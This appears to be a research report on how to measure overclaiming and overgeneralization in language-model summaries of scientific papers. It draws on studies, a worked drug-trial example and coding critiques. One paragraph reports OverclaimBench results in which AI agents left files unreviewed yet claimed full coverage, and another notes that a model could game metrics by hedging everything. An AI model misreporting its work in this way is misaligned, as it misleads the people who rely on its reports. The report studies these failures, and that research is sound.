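# Measuring overclaiming and overgeneralization in model-written summaries and arguments

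## What overclaiming is and how it differs from other errors

Overclaiming is stating a conclusion more broadly or more firmly than the evidence supports. Scientists, press officers and journalists all do it when they report research. It also appears in text from large language models, which researchers, doctors and students now use to summarize papers and answer questions about them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts and found that most of the ten models tested produced broader conclusions than the originals.

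A text can overclaim even when all its facts are correct. The study exists, the numbers are right, and the citation leads to the correct paper, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. This makes the error hard to spot and rather hard to define well enough to count.

A claim is one statement in a summary or argument that asserts a finding or conclusion, together with its qualifiers. The source is the text or body of evidence used to check the claim. Scope is the people, settings, times or cases that a claim covers. Strength is how firmly the author commits to the claim, from "may be linked to" up to "causes", and a hedge is a word or phrase that lowers strength, such as "may" or "suggests". Overgeneralization is overclaiming about scope, for example by moving from the people in a study to people in general. Underclaiming is the opposite error of making a claim narrower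 or weaker than its source warrants.

### One trial, six sentences

Suppose researchers run a 12-week trial of drug X in 180 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension (slightly raised blood pressure). The drug lowers systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 6 mmHg more than a placebo. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 11 mmHg, so the data are consistent with both an effect too small to matter to a patient and quite a large one. The researchers conclude that X "may lower" systolic pressure in such patients. Here are six ways to summarize this result.

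| Label | Summary sentence | Difference from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | None that matters |
| Wider scope | Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults with hypertension. | The age range and "mild" are gone; the hedge remains |
| Hedge removed | Over 12 weeks, drug X lowers systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | "May" is gone; the patients are the same |
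| Generic | Patients with hypertension have lower blood pressure on drug X. | A whole category of patients, with no quantifier, no time limit and no hedge |
| Recommendation | Adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension should take drug X. | A finding has become advice |
| Too weak | Over 12 weeks, drug X might have some effect on systolic pressure in some adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | The direction of the effect is gone, and the hedging is heavier |

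The second and third sentences each change one thing. The fourth changes several at once, as generics typically do. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%", so its exact scope is unclear. Peters and Chin-Yee give the example "children like sweets", which may refer to some, most or all children. They therefore count a change from a quantified finding to a generic as a broadening. They also count a change from past to present tense, since "lowered" describes one sample and "lowers" describes a standing property of the drug.

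The recommendation covers exactly the patients in the trial, but it assumes that the benefit outweighs side effects and cost and that no better drug is available. The result doesn't settle any of this. Peters and Chin-Yee also class such action-guiding statements as broader generalizations, because researchers may have deliberately avoided giving advice. The last sentence in the table is true, and the trial supports it, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the drug raises or lowers pressure.

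All six comparisons are with the source, not with the truth about drug X. If ten later trials confirm the effect, "drug X lowers systolic pressure" will be correct, but it will still have been an overclaim as a summary of this trial. Peters and Chin-Yee explicitly take this position, checking only whether a summary went beyond the original paper's generalizations and not whether those generalizations were warranted. *RIGOURATE* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It checks claims from papers' abstracts and introductions against the evidence in the same papers, so a paper can overclaim about its own results. If the paper on the invented trial had said "lowers", a summary that repeated the word would meet the first standard but might well fail the second.

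### Where scope ends and strength begins

The two dimensions look distinct in the table. In practice researchers draw the line between them in different places.

The most explicit scheme comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, who study graders, meaning language models that score text against written criteria. They make small edits to scientific claims. A scope edit makes a claim cover more situations, while a strength edit keeps the situations the same but states the claim with more commitment. Scope edits include widening the population, extending the claim to a neighbouring domain, restating one observation as a standing property, and strengthening a quantifier ("some patients" to "most patients"). Strength edits include removing a hedge, adding an intensifier ("substantially lowers"), and deleting the conditions under which the researchers observed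 the effect.

That last item is hard to classify. Deleting "over 12 weeks" from the faithful sentence makes the result cover treatment of any length, which seems to be a larger set of situations and so a change of scope by the paper's own definition. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, likewise hold that leaving out any relevant qualifier is an overgeneralization, and Peters and Chin-Yee describe the lost details as ones that limit the scope of a conclusion. The other reading has some merit, because a sentence without its conditions also sounds more certain. From here on, this report counts deleting a study's conditions as a change of scope, except where the results rest on a study's own coding.

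Whether deleted conditions count as strength edits affects the numbers. Chen and colleagues had 130 strength edits whose direction their human annotators had confirmed, and 33 of those were deleted conditions. Under the other convention, about a quarter of the edits would move to a different category.

Even the simplest case in the table requires a coding decision. Changing "may lower" to "lowers" produces a present-tense statement of a standing effect, so a coder who applied the rule about standing properties mechanically could code it as a change in scope. It makes more sense to code it as a change in strength, since the patients and the period stay the same.

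Some researchers do not separate the two dimensions. *RIGOURATE* assigns one continuous score for how far a claim's wording exceeds its evidence. Chen and colleagues also discuss work by Jiang and colleagues that merges the dimensions because a less specific claim and a more heavily hedged one both hold in more possible worlds. A single score is simpler to report and may be enough to judge whether a reader will be misled. It is less useful for fixing the text, because restoring "aged 60 to 75" is a different repair from restoring "may", and a method that achieves one may not achieve the other.

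### Why a citation check can pass an overclaim

Tools that check model-written text often test whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose the generic claim from the table cites the trial. The trial tested drug X in patients with hypertension, and their blood pressure fell, so a grader that looks for a match of topic and direction will accept the citation. Chen and colleagues write that a claim with the wrong scope "is not unsupported", so a measure of support would miss it. That is perhaps too strong as a general statement, since a check that required strict logical entailment would reject the generic claim. Whether a check catches the error depends largely on how strictly it defines support.

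In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions, along with sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. A grader then decided whether each quote supported its claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. Claude Opus 5 produced 645 claims with a genuine quote attached. The quotes at least partly supported 99.7% of these claims but fully supported only 37.8%, so a check that accepted partial support would have approved almost all of them.

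The other 62% are not all overclaims. Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures by type. Claude Opus 5 had 347 unsupported additions, where the claim included a detail that the quote did not cover, compared with 40 cases of inflated strength, 9 of inflated scope and 5 in which an association had become a cause. In one addition, about low-dose aspirin in pregnancy, the quote supported the dose and the purpose, but the claim also gave a starting point of 12 weeks' gestation. The claim was not exaggerated, but the quote was too short to support all of it. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had received, they found full support for 316 of the claims with unsupported additions.

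So the strict support rate doesn't measure overclaiming either. The three kinds of inflation make up 54 of the 645 claims, or about 8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's strict support rate was 73.5%, about twice the other model's, yet 44 of its 612 claims were inflated, or about 7%. Both percentages may be somewhat low, because each failing claim received only one label, and a claim that both added a detail and inflated a finding could have been counted as an addition.

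A check for overclaiming needs a way to record that the evidence is relevant but the wording is too strong. The grading instructions in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) count a claim as supported only if the reported results establish it "at the strength and scope the authors state", and they provide a separate label, "overstated". Evidence that merely repeats the authors' own judgment does not count as support for that judgment. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as peer reviewers, rates a reviewer's claims about a paper's novelty on two axes. The first is whether the evidence supports the claim, and the second is whether the claim is accurate, overstated or understated. Under that scheme, the generic claim about drug X could score well on the first axis and still be rated overstated on the second.

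*PRISM* also has the advantage of including "understated" among its labels. A check for support rarely catches underclaiming, because strong evidence also supports weak statements. The "too weak" sentence would pass as fully supported under the instructions in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, and it would score as well as the faithful one on *RIGOURATE*'s scale, which measures only overstatement. A model could therefore score perfectly on such measures by hedging every claim until it meant very little.

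### Errors that resemble overclaiming

Fabrication, usually called hallucination, is the best-known failure of language models. A summary would contain a fabrication if it gave the effect of drug X as 16 mmHg or cited a second trial that nobody ran. Looking up the number or the trial exposes a fabrication but not an overclaim, because the numbers and trials cited in an overclaim match the source. Wright (2022) argued in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that sorting scientific claims into true and false, as automated fact checking does, similarly misses the subtle changes in information that are common in science journalism. He proposed finding pairs of texts that discuss the same finding and measuring how the information changes from one to the other. A related failure, smoothing, occurs when a writer draws on several documents and turns mixed or conditional evidence into one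 decisive conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measures smoothing in reports by AI research agents.

A model's confidence in its own answers is a separate matter, although people use the word "calibration" for both. If a model says it is 90% sure that drug X lowers blood pressure, we can test its calibration by collecting many answers it gave with 90% confidence and checking whether about nine in ten are right. Chen and colleagues describe linguistic calibration as a match between the confidence an agent expresses and its competence. The "may" in the faithful sentence expresses uncertainty about the trial's finding, so the summary should keep it even if there is no doubt about what the paper reported. A model could be well calibrated on factual questions and still drop hedges whenever it summarises.

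"Overclaiming" also refers to AI agents reporting work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to measure this. They asked agents to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of the agent's tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews it explicitly claimed full coverage. The five scenarios were designed to be demanding, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for agent work in general. An agent's report is checked against a log of its own actions, while a summary is checked against a text about the world, so a method that detects one kind of overclaim will not detect the other.

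### Exaggeration before language models

Overgeneralization predates language models. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists have a generalization bias, an automatic tendency to extend results from a sample to a wider population even when the evidence does not justify it. Part of their argument is that people cannot keep track of all the qualifiers a fully accurate claim would need, so they drop them by default. For example, "healthy nutrition increases people's life expectancy" would need exceptions for food intolerances, eating disorders, people who eat too much healthy food, and endless other cases.

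The rest of the case draws on psychology experiments, two of which bear closely on generics. Sutherland and colleagues had participants memorise statements about made-up animals, and on average the participants misremembered 63.5% of the statements about "many" animals as generics. Giving them a second task to occupy their attention made no significant difference, which suggests that the slip is automatic. Cimpian and colleagues told people that 30% of an invented species, "lorches", had some feature, and people tended to accept that "lorches have" the feature. Others were told the generic and asked to guess the percentage, and they put it above 90%. If readers of science behave like that, a writer can in good faith turn a claim about a minority into a generic, and a reader can take the generic to mean nearly everyone, without either noticing the change. Peters and colleagues caution that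 these experiments used Western samples and fictional kinds.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) produced the standard figures on exaggeration in research news in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 health-related press releases from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They coded all three for advice, for causal claims drawn from correlations, and for conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

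| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases: Sumner and colleagues | Share of releases: Bratton and colleagues | Share of news stories when the release was / was not exaggerated: Sumner and colleagues | The same: Bratton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Conclusion about humans from non-human research | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

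When a press release exaggerated causal claims or conclusions about humans, the news usually did too. This pattern disappeared for advice, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coding counts the warning as exaggerated advice because it was not in the journal article. The "recommendation" sentence about drug X is a clear overclaim, but the chocolate example shows that added advice is not always one. The rate of causal exaggeration may also change quite quickly. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a fall from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity. The margins of error were wide, and the paper warns that natural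 fluctuation could explain the fall.

These figures are shares of documents, while Zhang and colleagues report shares of claims. An overclaiming rate of 33% means something different in each case, because a long document has more chances to contain an overclaim.

Sumner and colleagues add that using the journal article as the baseline does not assume that the article is right. Many papers already exaggerate, so the true rates are probably higher than the measured ones. The same caution applies to summaries by language models. If a model faithfully condensed one of the exaggerated press releases, its summary would repeat the exaggeration and still score perfectly when checked against the release. Only a comparison with the paper, or with the data in the paper, would reveal the error.

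## Choosing the evidence and extracting the claims

Anyone who measures overclaiming has to decide what evidence to check the text against and what to count as one item. These decisions can greatly change a summary's score, so an overclaiming rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows both.

### One sentence and four kinds of evidence

Suppose the drug X researchers give their "may lower" conclusion in the body of the paper, but write in the abstract that drug X lowers blood pressure in older adults with hypertension. A language model then writes the summary sentence "Drug X lowers blood pressure in older adults with hypertension."

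| Evidence used for the check | What it contains | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract | The same statement | Faithful |
| The full paper | A 12-week trial in mild hypertension, an interval from 1 to 11 mmHg, and "may lower" | Overclaim: "may", "mild" and the 12 weeks are gone |
| All the documents that a longer report cites | This trial and a second one that found no effect | Overclaim: the conflicting result is gone too |
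| An outside grade of the evidence | An expert panel's rating of "low certainty" | Overclaim in strength; the rating doesn't settle scope |

If the model saw only the abstract and repeated its exaggeration, it added none of its own, but its readers will still be misled. Checking the summary against the abstract measures what the model added, while checking it against the full paper also catches what the researchers exaggerated, so running both checks separates the two. *RIGOURATE* measures only the researchers' exaggeration, since it checks papers against themselves. If the model had the full paper and still copied the abstract's overclaim, it is reasonable to count the overclaim against the model, because the qualifiers were available.

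Using all the cited documents as evidence makes sense for a report that draws on many papers, although it holds an AI agent responsible for text it may never have opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited. Holding the agent responsible for all of them still seems right, since readers will assume that a writer has read what it cites.

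An outside grade can reverse a verdict in either direction. If a panel had ten good trials and rated the certainty high, "lowers" would be justified even though this paper supports only "may lower".

### Abstracts as a lenient reference

Abstracts are short, easy to obtain and written by people who know the work. *Less is More* (2026) notes that datasets for scientific summarization commonly treat abstracts as gold reference summaries. It also lists studies of biomedical papers that found abstracts with missing information, inconsistent numbers, incomplete reports of harms, and conclusions stronger than the evidence. A related problem is spin, wording or emphasis that makes results look more favourable than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) gave language models pairs of medical abstracts, one with spin and one without, and asked how well the treatment had worked. The models' answers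 generally differed more between the two versions than human experts' answers did.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines whether claims are stronger in abstracts than in other parts of a paper. Thelwall took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight MDPI journals, in fields ranging from chemistry and electronics to the humanities. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, the full text of each article and had it name the main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the author claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Asking for the main result first made it more likely that all three ratings concerned the same claim. Thelwall dropped articles that lacked any of the three scores, which left 14,149 articles, with between 193 (*Humanities*) and 2,955 (*Healthcare*) per journal.

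In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was strongest in the abstract in some of these journals, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and in the conclusions in others. Most of the differences were statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings were similar across sections. In a separate rating of whole articles, these two fields also had the weakest claims overall, and the formal sciences had the strongest.

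Thelwall infers that models which read only abstracts may describe findings with too much certainty. This is plausible, but the study tested only part of it. GPT-OSS 120B was given the whole article when it rated the abstract, and no model wrote a summary from an abstract alone. The ratings also compare sections with each other, not with the data, so a discussion that is less certain than the abstract might be too cautious. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and outside *Healthcare* fewer than half of the sampled articles had all three scores. He did not compare the ratings with human judgments, which is fair because he was asking how models rate certainty. But as a result, the study does not show how often the abstracts overclaimed.

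### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

The standard set by abstracts may also change over time. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and split them into those from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured how often ten hedging words, including "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely", appeared in the abstracts. The frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release to 1.45 after it. The frequency of a set of assertive words, such as "demonstrate" and "prove", hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

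The change is smaller than the percentage suggests. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge per three abstracts to one per four. The effect size was −0.081 on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means the largest possible fall. The shift is still statistically very clear because there were so many papers.

The decline appeared at both conferences with papers from before and after the cut-off (31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR), so a changing mix of conferences can't fully explain it. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms should also have increased assertive language. They interpret the loss of hedges without that increase as consistent with language models removing expressions of caution.

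This argument is rather weak. Authors can stop hedging without adding assertive words, and some words on the assertive list, such as "outperform", describe benchmark results more than certainty. The researchers also did not identify which authors had used a language model. They acknowledge that their single cut-off date does not account for gradual adoption, and they did not adjust for topic or paper length. Hedging was also declining elsewhere before these tools existed. Thelwall cites Yao and colleagues, who counted hedges in 2,652 articles in *Science* and found a fall between 1997 and 2021. Even if language models caused the decline, a word count can't show whether the evidence called for the missing hedges.

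*SciZoom* shows why the choice of reference matters. In the introduction, Jang and colleagues call their analysis "empirical evidence that LLM-assisted writing produces more confident" prose, but in the discussion they write only that the pattern "is consistent with" such an effect. A summary that repeated the introduction would be faithful to it but overclaim relative to the analysis.

### Finding the evidence in a full paper

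Checking against the full paper is stricter, but the grader has to find the relevant passages in a long text. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIM-BENCH, a benchmark that tests how well models do this. PhD students marked the claims in 100 papers on artificial intelligence and linked each one to passages that supported or contradicted it. They could not take evidence from the abstract or introduction, so an earlier statement of a claim could not count as support for it.

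The researchers then asked six models to find the claims and the evidence. They tried a single prompt for everything, a sequence of prompts for claims, evidence and conclusions, and a separate search for each claim. Precision is the share of the passages a model returned that the annotators had also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' passages that the model found. These are the best results across the three methods:

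| Model | Claims: precision / recall | Evidence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.34 / 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.66 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.63 |

Javaji and colleagues give some higher best-case figures for claims elsewhere in the paper, including a recall of 0.81 for GPT-4-Turbo, so the claim columns are only approximate. The evidence columns matter more here, and even GPT-4-Turbo missed about 31% of the marked evidence. If a missed passage is the one that limits a claim to mild hypertension, the grader will approve a claim about hypertension in general. Searching for evidence claim by claim found more of it but also brought in more noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 639 claim–evidence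 pairs this way, compared with 174 when it handled the claims together in stages.

The low precision is partly a problem with the answer key. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence. Several passages can support the same claim, and people legitimately choose different ones, so some of the models' "wrong" passages were probably acceptable. The models all date from 2024, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current models, but better models would not remove the disagreement among human annotators.

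### How splitting a sentence loses its qualifiers

The other decision is what to count as one claim. Many fact-checking tools follow FActScore (Min et al., 2023) and split text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. "France is located in Europe" is complete without any qualification. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) contrasts it with the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The atomic fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" leaves out the date and the exclusion. But if the statement is kept whole, one wrong year makes all of it count as false.

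Hedged findings suffer more from this treatment. Take the faithful sentence "Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension." A careless extractor could turn it into four facts:

- Drug X lowers systolic pressure.
- The treatment lasted 12 weeks.
- The patients were aged 60 to 75.
- The patients had mild hypertension.

The first fact is an overclaim that the extractor introduced. Keeping "may" would fix its strength but not its scope. The other three facts are true but no longer limit the first. A strict grader would report one overclaim in four facts, even though the original sentence contained none. A lenient grader would accept all four, but it would also accept "drug X lowers systolic pressure" when the original sentence did claim that for everyone. With the qualifiers in separate facts, neither grader can distinguish a properly qualified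 sentence from an overclaim.

*MedScore* (2025) calls such facts "incomplete" and gives examples from medical answers that GPT-4o-mini split using FActScore's method. Hedges also disappear when AI agents condense statements into stored memories, as *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found with several extraction models.

An extraction instruction should therefore preserve four parts of a claim, which for drug X are the direction of the effect ("lower"), the confidence ("may"), the scope (adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension) and the conditions (over 12 weeks). The simplest way is to copy the whole statement, as the extractor in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* does with each main conclusion.

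To measure overclaiming, an extracted claim must be neither stronger nor weaker than the original. General standards for claim extraction only partly ensure this. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires the original text to entail the extracted claim, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must be true as well. This rules out turning "may lower" into "lowers", but it allows claims to be weakened. For example, "drug X greatly lowers blood pressure in everyone" entails "drug X affects blood pressure", so an extractor could satisfy the rule while deleting the exaggeration.

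Their test for missing context has a similar gap. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a problem when restoring it could change the verdict or the evidence behind it. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If an extractor returned only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might judge the claim false after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. Suppose, though, that other trials show drug X working in younger patients too. A fact-checker would accept the claim about drug X with or without the ages, so their test might not flag dropping them. A grader comparing that claim with the single trial would still blame the summary for the extractor's omission.

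Fact-checking extractors may also discard some overclaims before grading begins. Metropolitansky and Larson's method keeps only content that someone could verify as true or false, so it would probably drop the recommendation "adults with mild hypertension should take drug X."

*TriQua* offers a compromise by storing a core fact with its qualifiers attached and scoring each part, so a statement with a wrong year loses one point but keeps credit for the rest. This helps locate errors, but the score covers only what the text states, so it doesn't penalize a summary for omitting "mild". To count omissions, the grader would also need a list of the qualifiers in the source.

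Splitting short claims may not be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on claims supplied with evidence, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, checking each claim whole scored 86.2%, *TriQua* 85.9%, and a method that used simple facts without qualifiers 81.1%. With a smaller model, checking whole claims scored 87.6% and *TriQua* 83.5%. These results support leaving a one-sentence conclusion intact, but the tests covered general fact checking and don't show how well any of the methods detects a missing hedge.

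### Rates per summary and per claim

The unit also determines the denominator of the overclaiming rate. Only the last sentence of this summary overclaims: "Researchers gave 180 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension either drug X or a placebo. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 6 mmHg more with drug X (95% interval 1 to 11). Drug X therefore lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension."

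| Unit | Number that overclaim | Overclaiming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Atomic fact | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Claim (a finding or conclusion) | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Concluding claim only | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The atomic facts here are the comparison with a placebo, the number of patients, their ages, their condition, the duration, the effect, its interval and the conclusion. Another extractor might list fewer facts or more. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no clear endpoint, since a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield "California exists". From the same 200 GPT-4 responses, Liu and colleagues obtained 5,198 facts with one method, 10,686 with another, and 15,216 units with *TriQua* when they counted each core fact and qualifier separately. The same number of errors would give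 an error rate almost three times as high under the first count as under the last.

The per-summary rate depends heavily on the summary's length. If each claim independently has a probability *p* of overclaiming, a summary with *n* claims contains at least one overclaim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 10%, that is 41% for five claims and 88% for twenty. Real overclaims probably cluster, because a model that drops one hedge is likely to drop others, which would make the per-summary rate lower than the formula predicts. A per-claim rate doesn't grow with length in this way, but a model can lower it by adding safe, trivial findings around the same exaggerated conclusion. Counting only concluding claims prevents this dilution, but it misses exaggerated findings elsewhere in the text and depends on the extractor to recognise a conclusion. Publishing the per-summary and per-claim rates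 with the average number of claims per summary would let readers see how much of a difference between two models comes from length.

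## Coding broadened conclusions by hand in single-paper summaries

A summary of one paper is the simplest kind to check because the coder compares only two texts. Peters and Chin-Yee studied such summaries on a large scale, and two of their findings have become well known. Three of the models overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, and model-written summaries were "nearly five times" as likely as human ones to contain broad conclusions. Both figures are easy to misread without knowing what the coders counted.

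### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The researchers took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals, working backwards from December 2023. Four of the journals were medical (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and four covered other sciences, including *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers added 100 full-length articles on clinical studies from the same medical journals to these 200 abstracts. Each article already had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts.

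The first four models, chosen in January 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers tested six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They used some models through a programming interface, where they could set the temperature (the randomness of the output), and others through public chat websites. Every model received a plain request for a summary, and some also received two other prompts, one to work step by step and one to avoid inaccuracies. This produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Several models repeated the task on the same texts, and the results did not change significantly.

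The six newer models summarized only the medical abstracts, and only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the full articles.

### How the coders reached a verdict

The coders looked for generics, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations. They coded the whole text as "generalized" if its result claims contained one or more of these, and as "restricted" otherwise.

Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication coded the texts using preregistered criteria. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, independently coded 100 of the texts. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95), and the coders settled disagreements by discussion. The paper mentions blinding only for the third coder, so the other two may have known which texts came from a model, but the close agreement suggests this made little difference.

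Peters and Chin-Yee then counted overgeneralization in two ways. A "specific" overgeneralization is a generalized summary of a restricted original. The "overall" figure is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized originals, so summaries that narrow a conclusion cancel out summaries that broaden one.

Suppose the abstract on drug X has one result sentence: "Over 12 weeks, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo in 180 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension." The sentence is in the past tense, describes a particular sample and contains no advice, so the abstract counts as restricted. Here is how a coder following the published definitions would handle two one-sentence summaries.

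| Coder's question | "Drug X lowers systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension." | "Drug X lowered systolic pressure in adults with hypertension." |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result in the present tense? | Yes | No |
| Is it a generic? | Yes: present tense, no quantifier | No: generics are in the present tense |
| Does it recommend anything? | No | No |
| Verdict on the summary | Generalized | Restricted |
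| Specific overgeneralization? | Yes | No |

The "lowered" sentence passes even though it omits the age range and the word "mild", which widens the scope by any ordinary standard. The "lowers" sentence describes the right patients but fails.

Suppose the abstract also ends with the conclusion that drug X "may lower" systolic pressure in such patients. Peters and Chin-Yee count present-tense claims like this as generalizations, even when they are hedged with words like "may" or "suggests". The abstract would then already be generalized, so no summary of it could count as a specific overgeneralization, not even "drug X cures hypertension". A summary that changed "may lower" to "lowers" would not be counted either, because the study measures only some changes of scope and none of strength.

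Most of the verdicts seem to have depended on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by kind for the four older models, in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of specific overgeneralizations equals the number of changes from past to present tense. With the plain prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had 41 of each and Claude 2 had 10 of each. The definitions make this likely, because any text with a generic also has a present-tense claim. GPT-4 Turbo produced even more changes to generics (51), presumably because some summaries introduced a generic where the abstract already had another present-tense claim. Peters and Chin-Yee report that changes to generics were the most frequent kind, but a coder who had looked only at tense would have reached the same totals for these models.

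This is a problem for their suggestion that developers could automatically rewrite users' prompts to ask for past-tense summaries. A model that complied would score almost perfectly under this coding, even if it left out every detail about the patients.

### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized. The table shows how many of each model's summaries were generalized and how far that number exceeded 20.

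| Model | Generalized summaries out of 100, plain prompt | Net increase, plain prompt | Net increase across three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | 14 to 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | 30 to 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 | Plain prompt only |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | Plain prompt only |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 45 to 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | Plain prompt only |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 56 to 73 |
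| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 4 to 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | Plain prompt only |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 26 to 67 |

The 26–73% range runs from DeepSeek's result with the plain prompt to LLaMA 3.3's with the prompt to avoid inaccuracies. It covers net increases for the three worst models on medical abstracts, so it does not describe language models in general.

These percentages also understate how often the worst models broadened a conclusion when they could, because only the 80 restricted abstracts could produce a specific overgeneralization. With the plain prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them (89%), ChatGPT-4o 48 (60%), DeepSeek 29 (36%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14 (18%). Narrowing was rare, with two to five cases per newer model.

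A model can have a net increase near zero and still be unfaithful, because broadened and narrowed conclusions cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, so its score looks excellent even though it changed the scope of 23 conclusions.

The researchers tested the differences with a mixed logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a generalized conclusion vary with the model, prompt and temperature, and accounts for many summaries sharing an abstract. They report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts did, the exceptions being GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. They count ChatGPT-4.5 among the six, but its *p*-value of 0.047 misses the 0.025 threshold they had set to allow for multiple tests, so only five models pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a *p*-value of 0.064, is listed among the models that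 "did not significantly differ", but it produced 40 generalized summaries, almost as many as ChatGPT-4.5's 41 and twice the abstracts' 20. The evidence that Claude models did well is therefore good for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but rather weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

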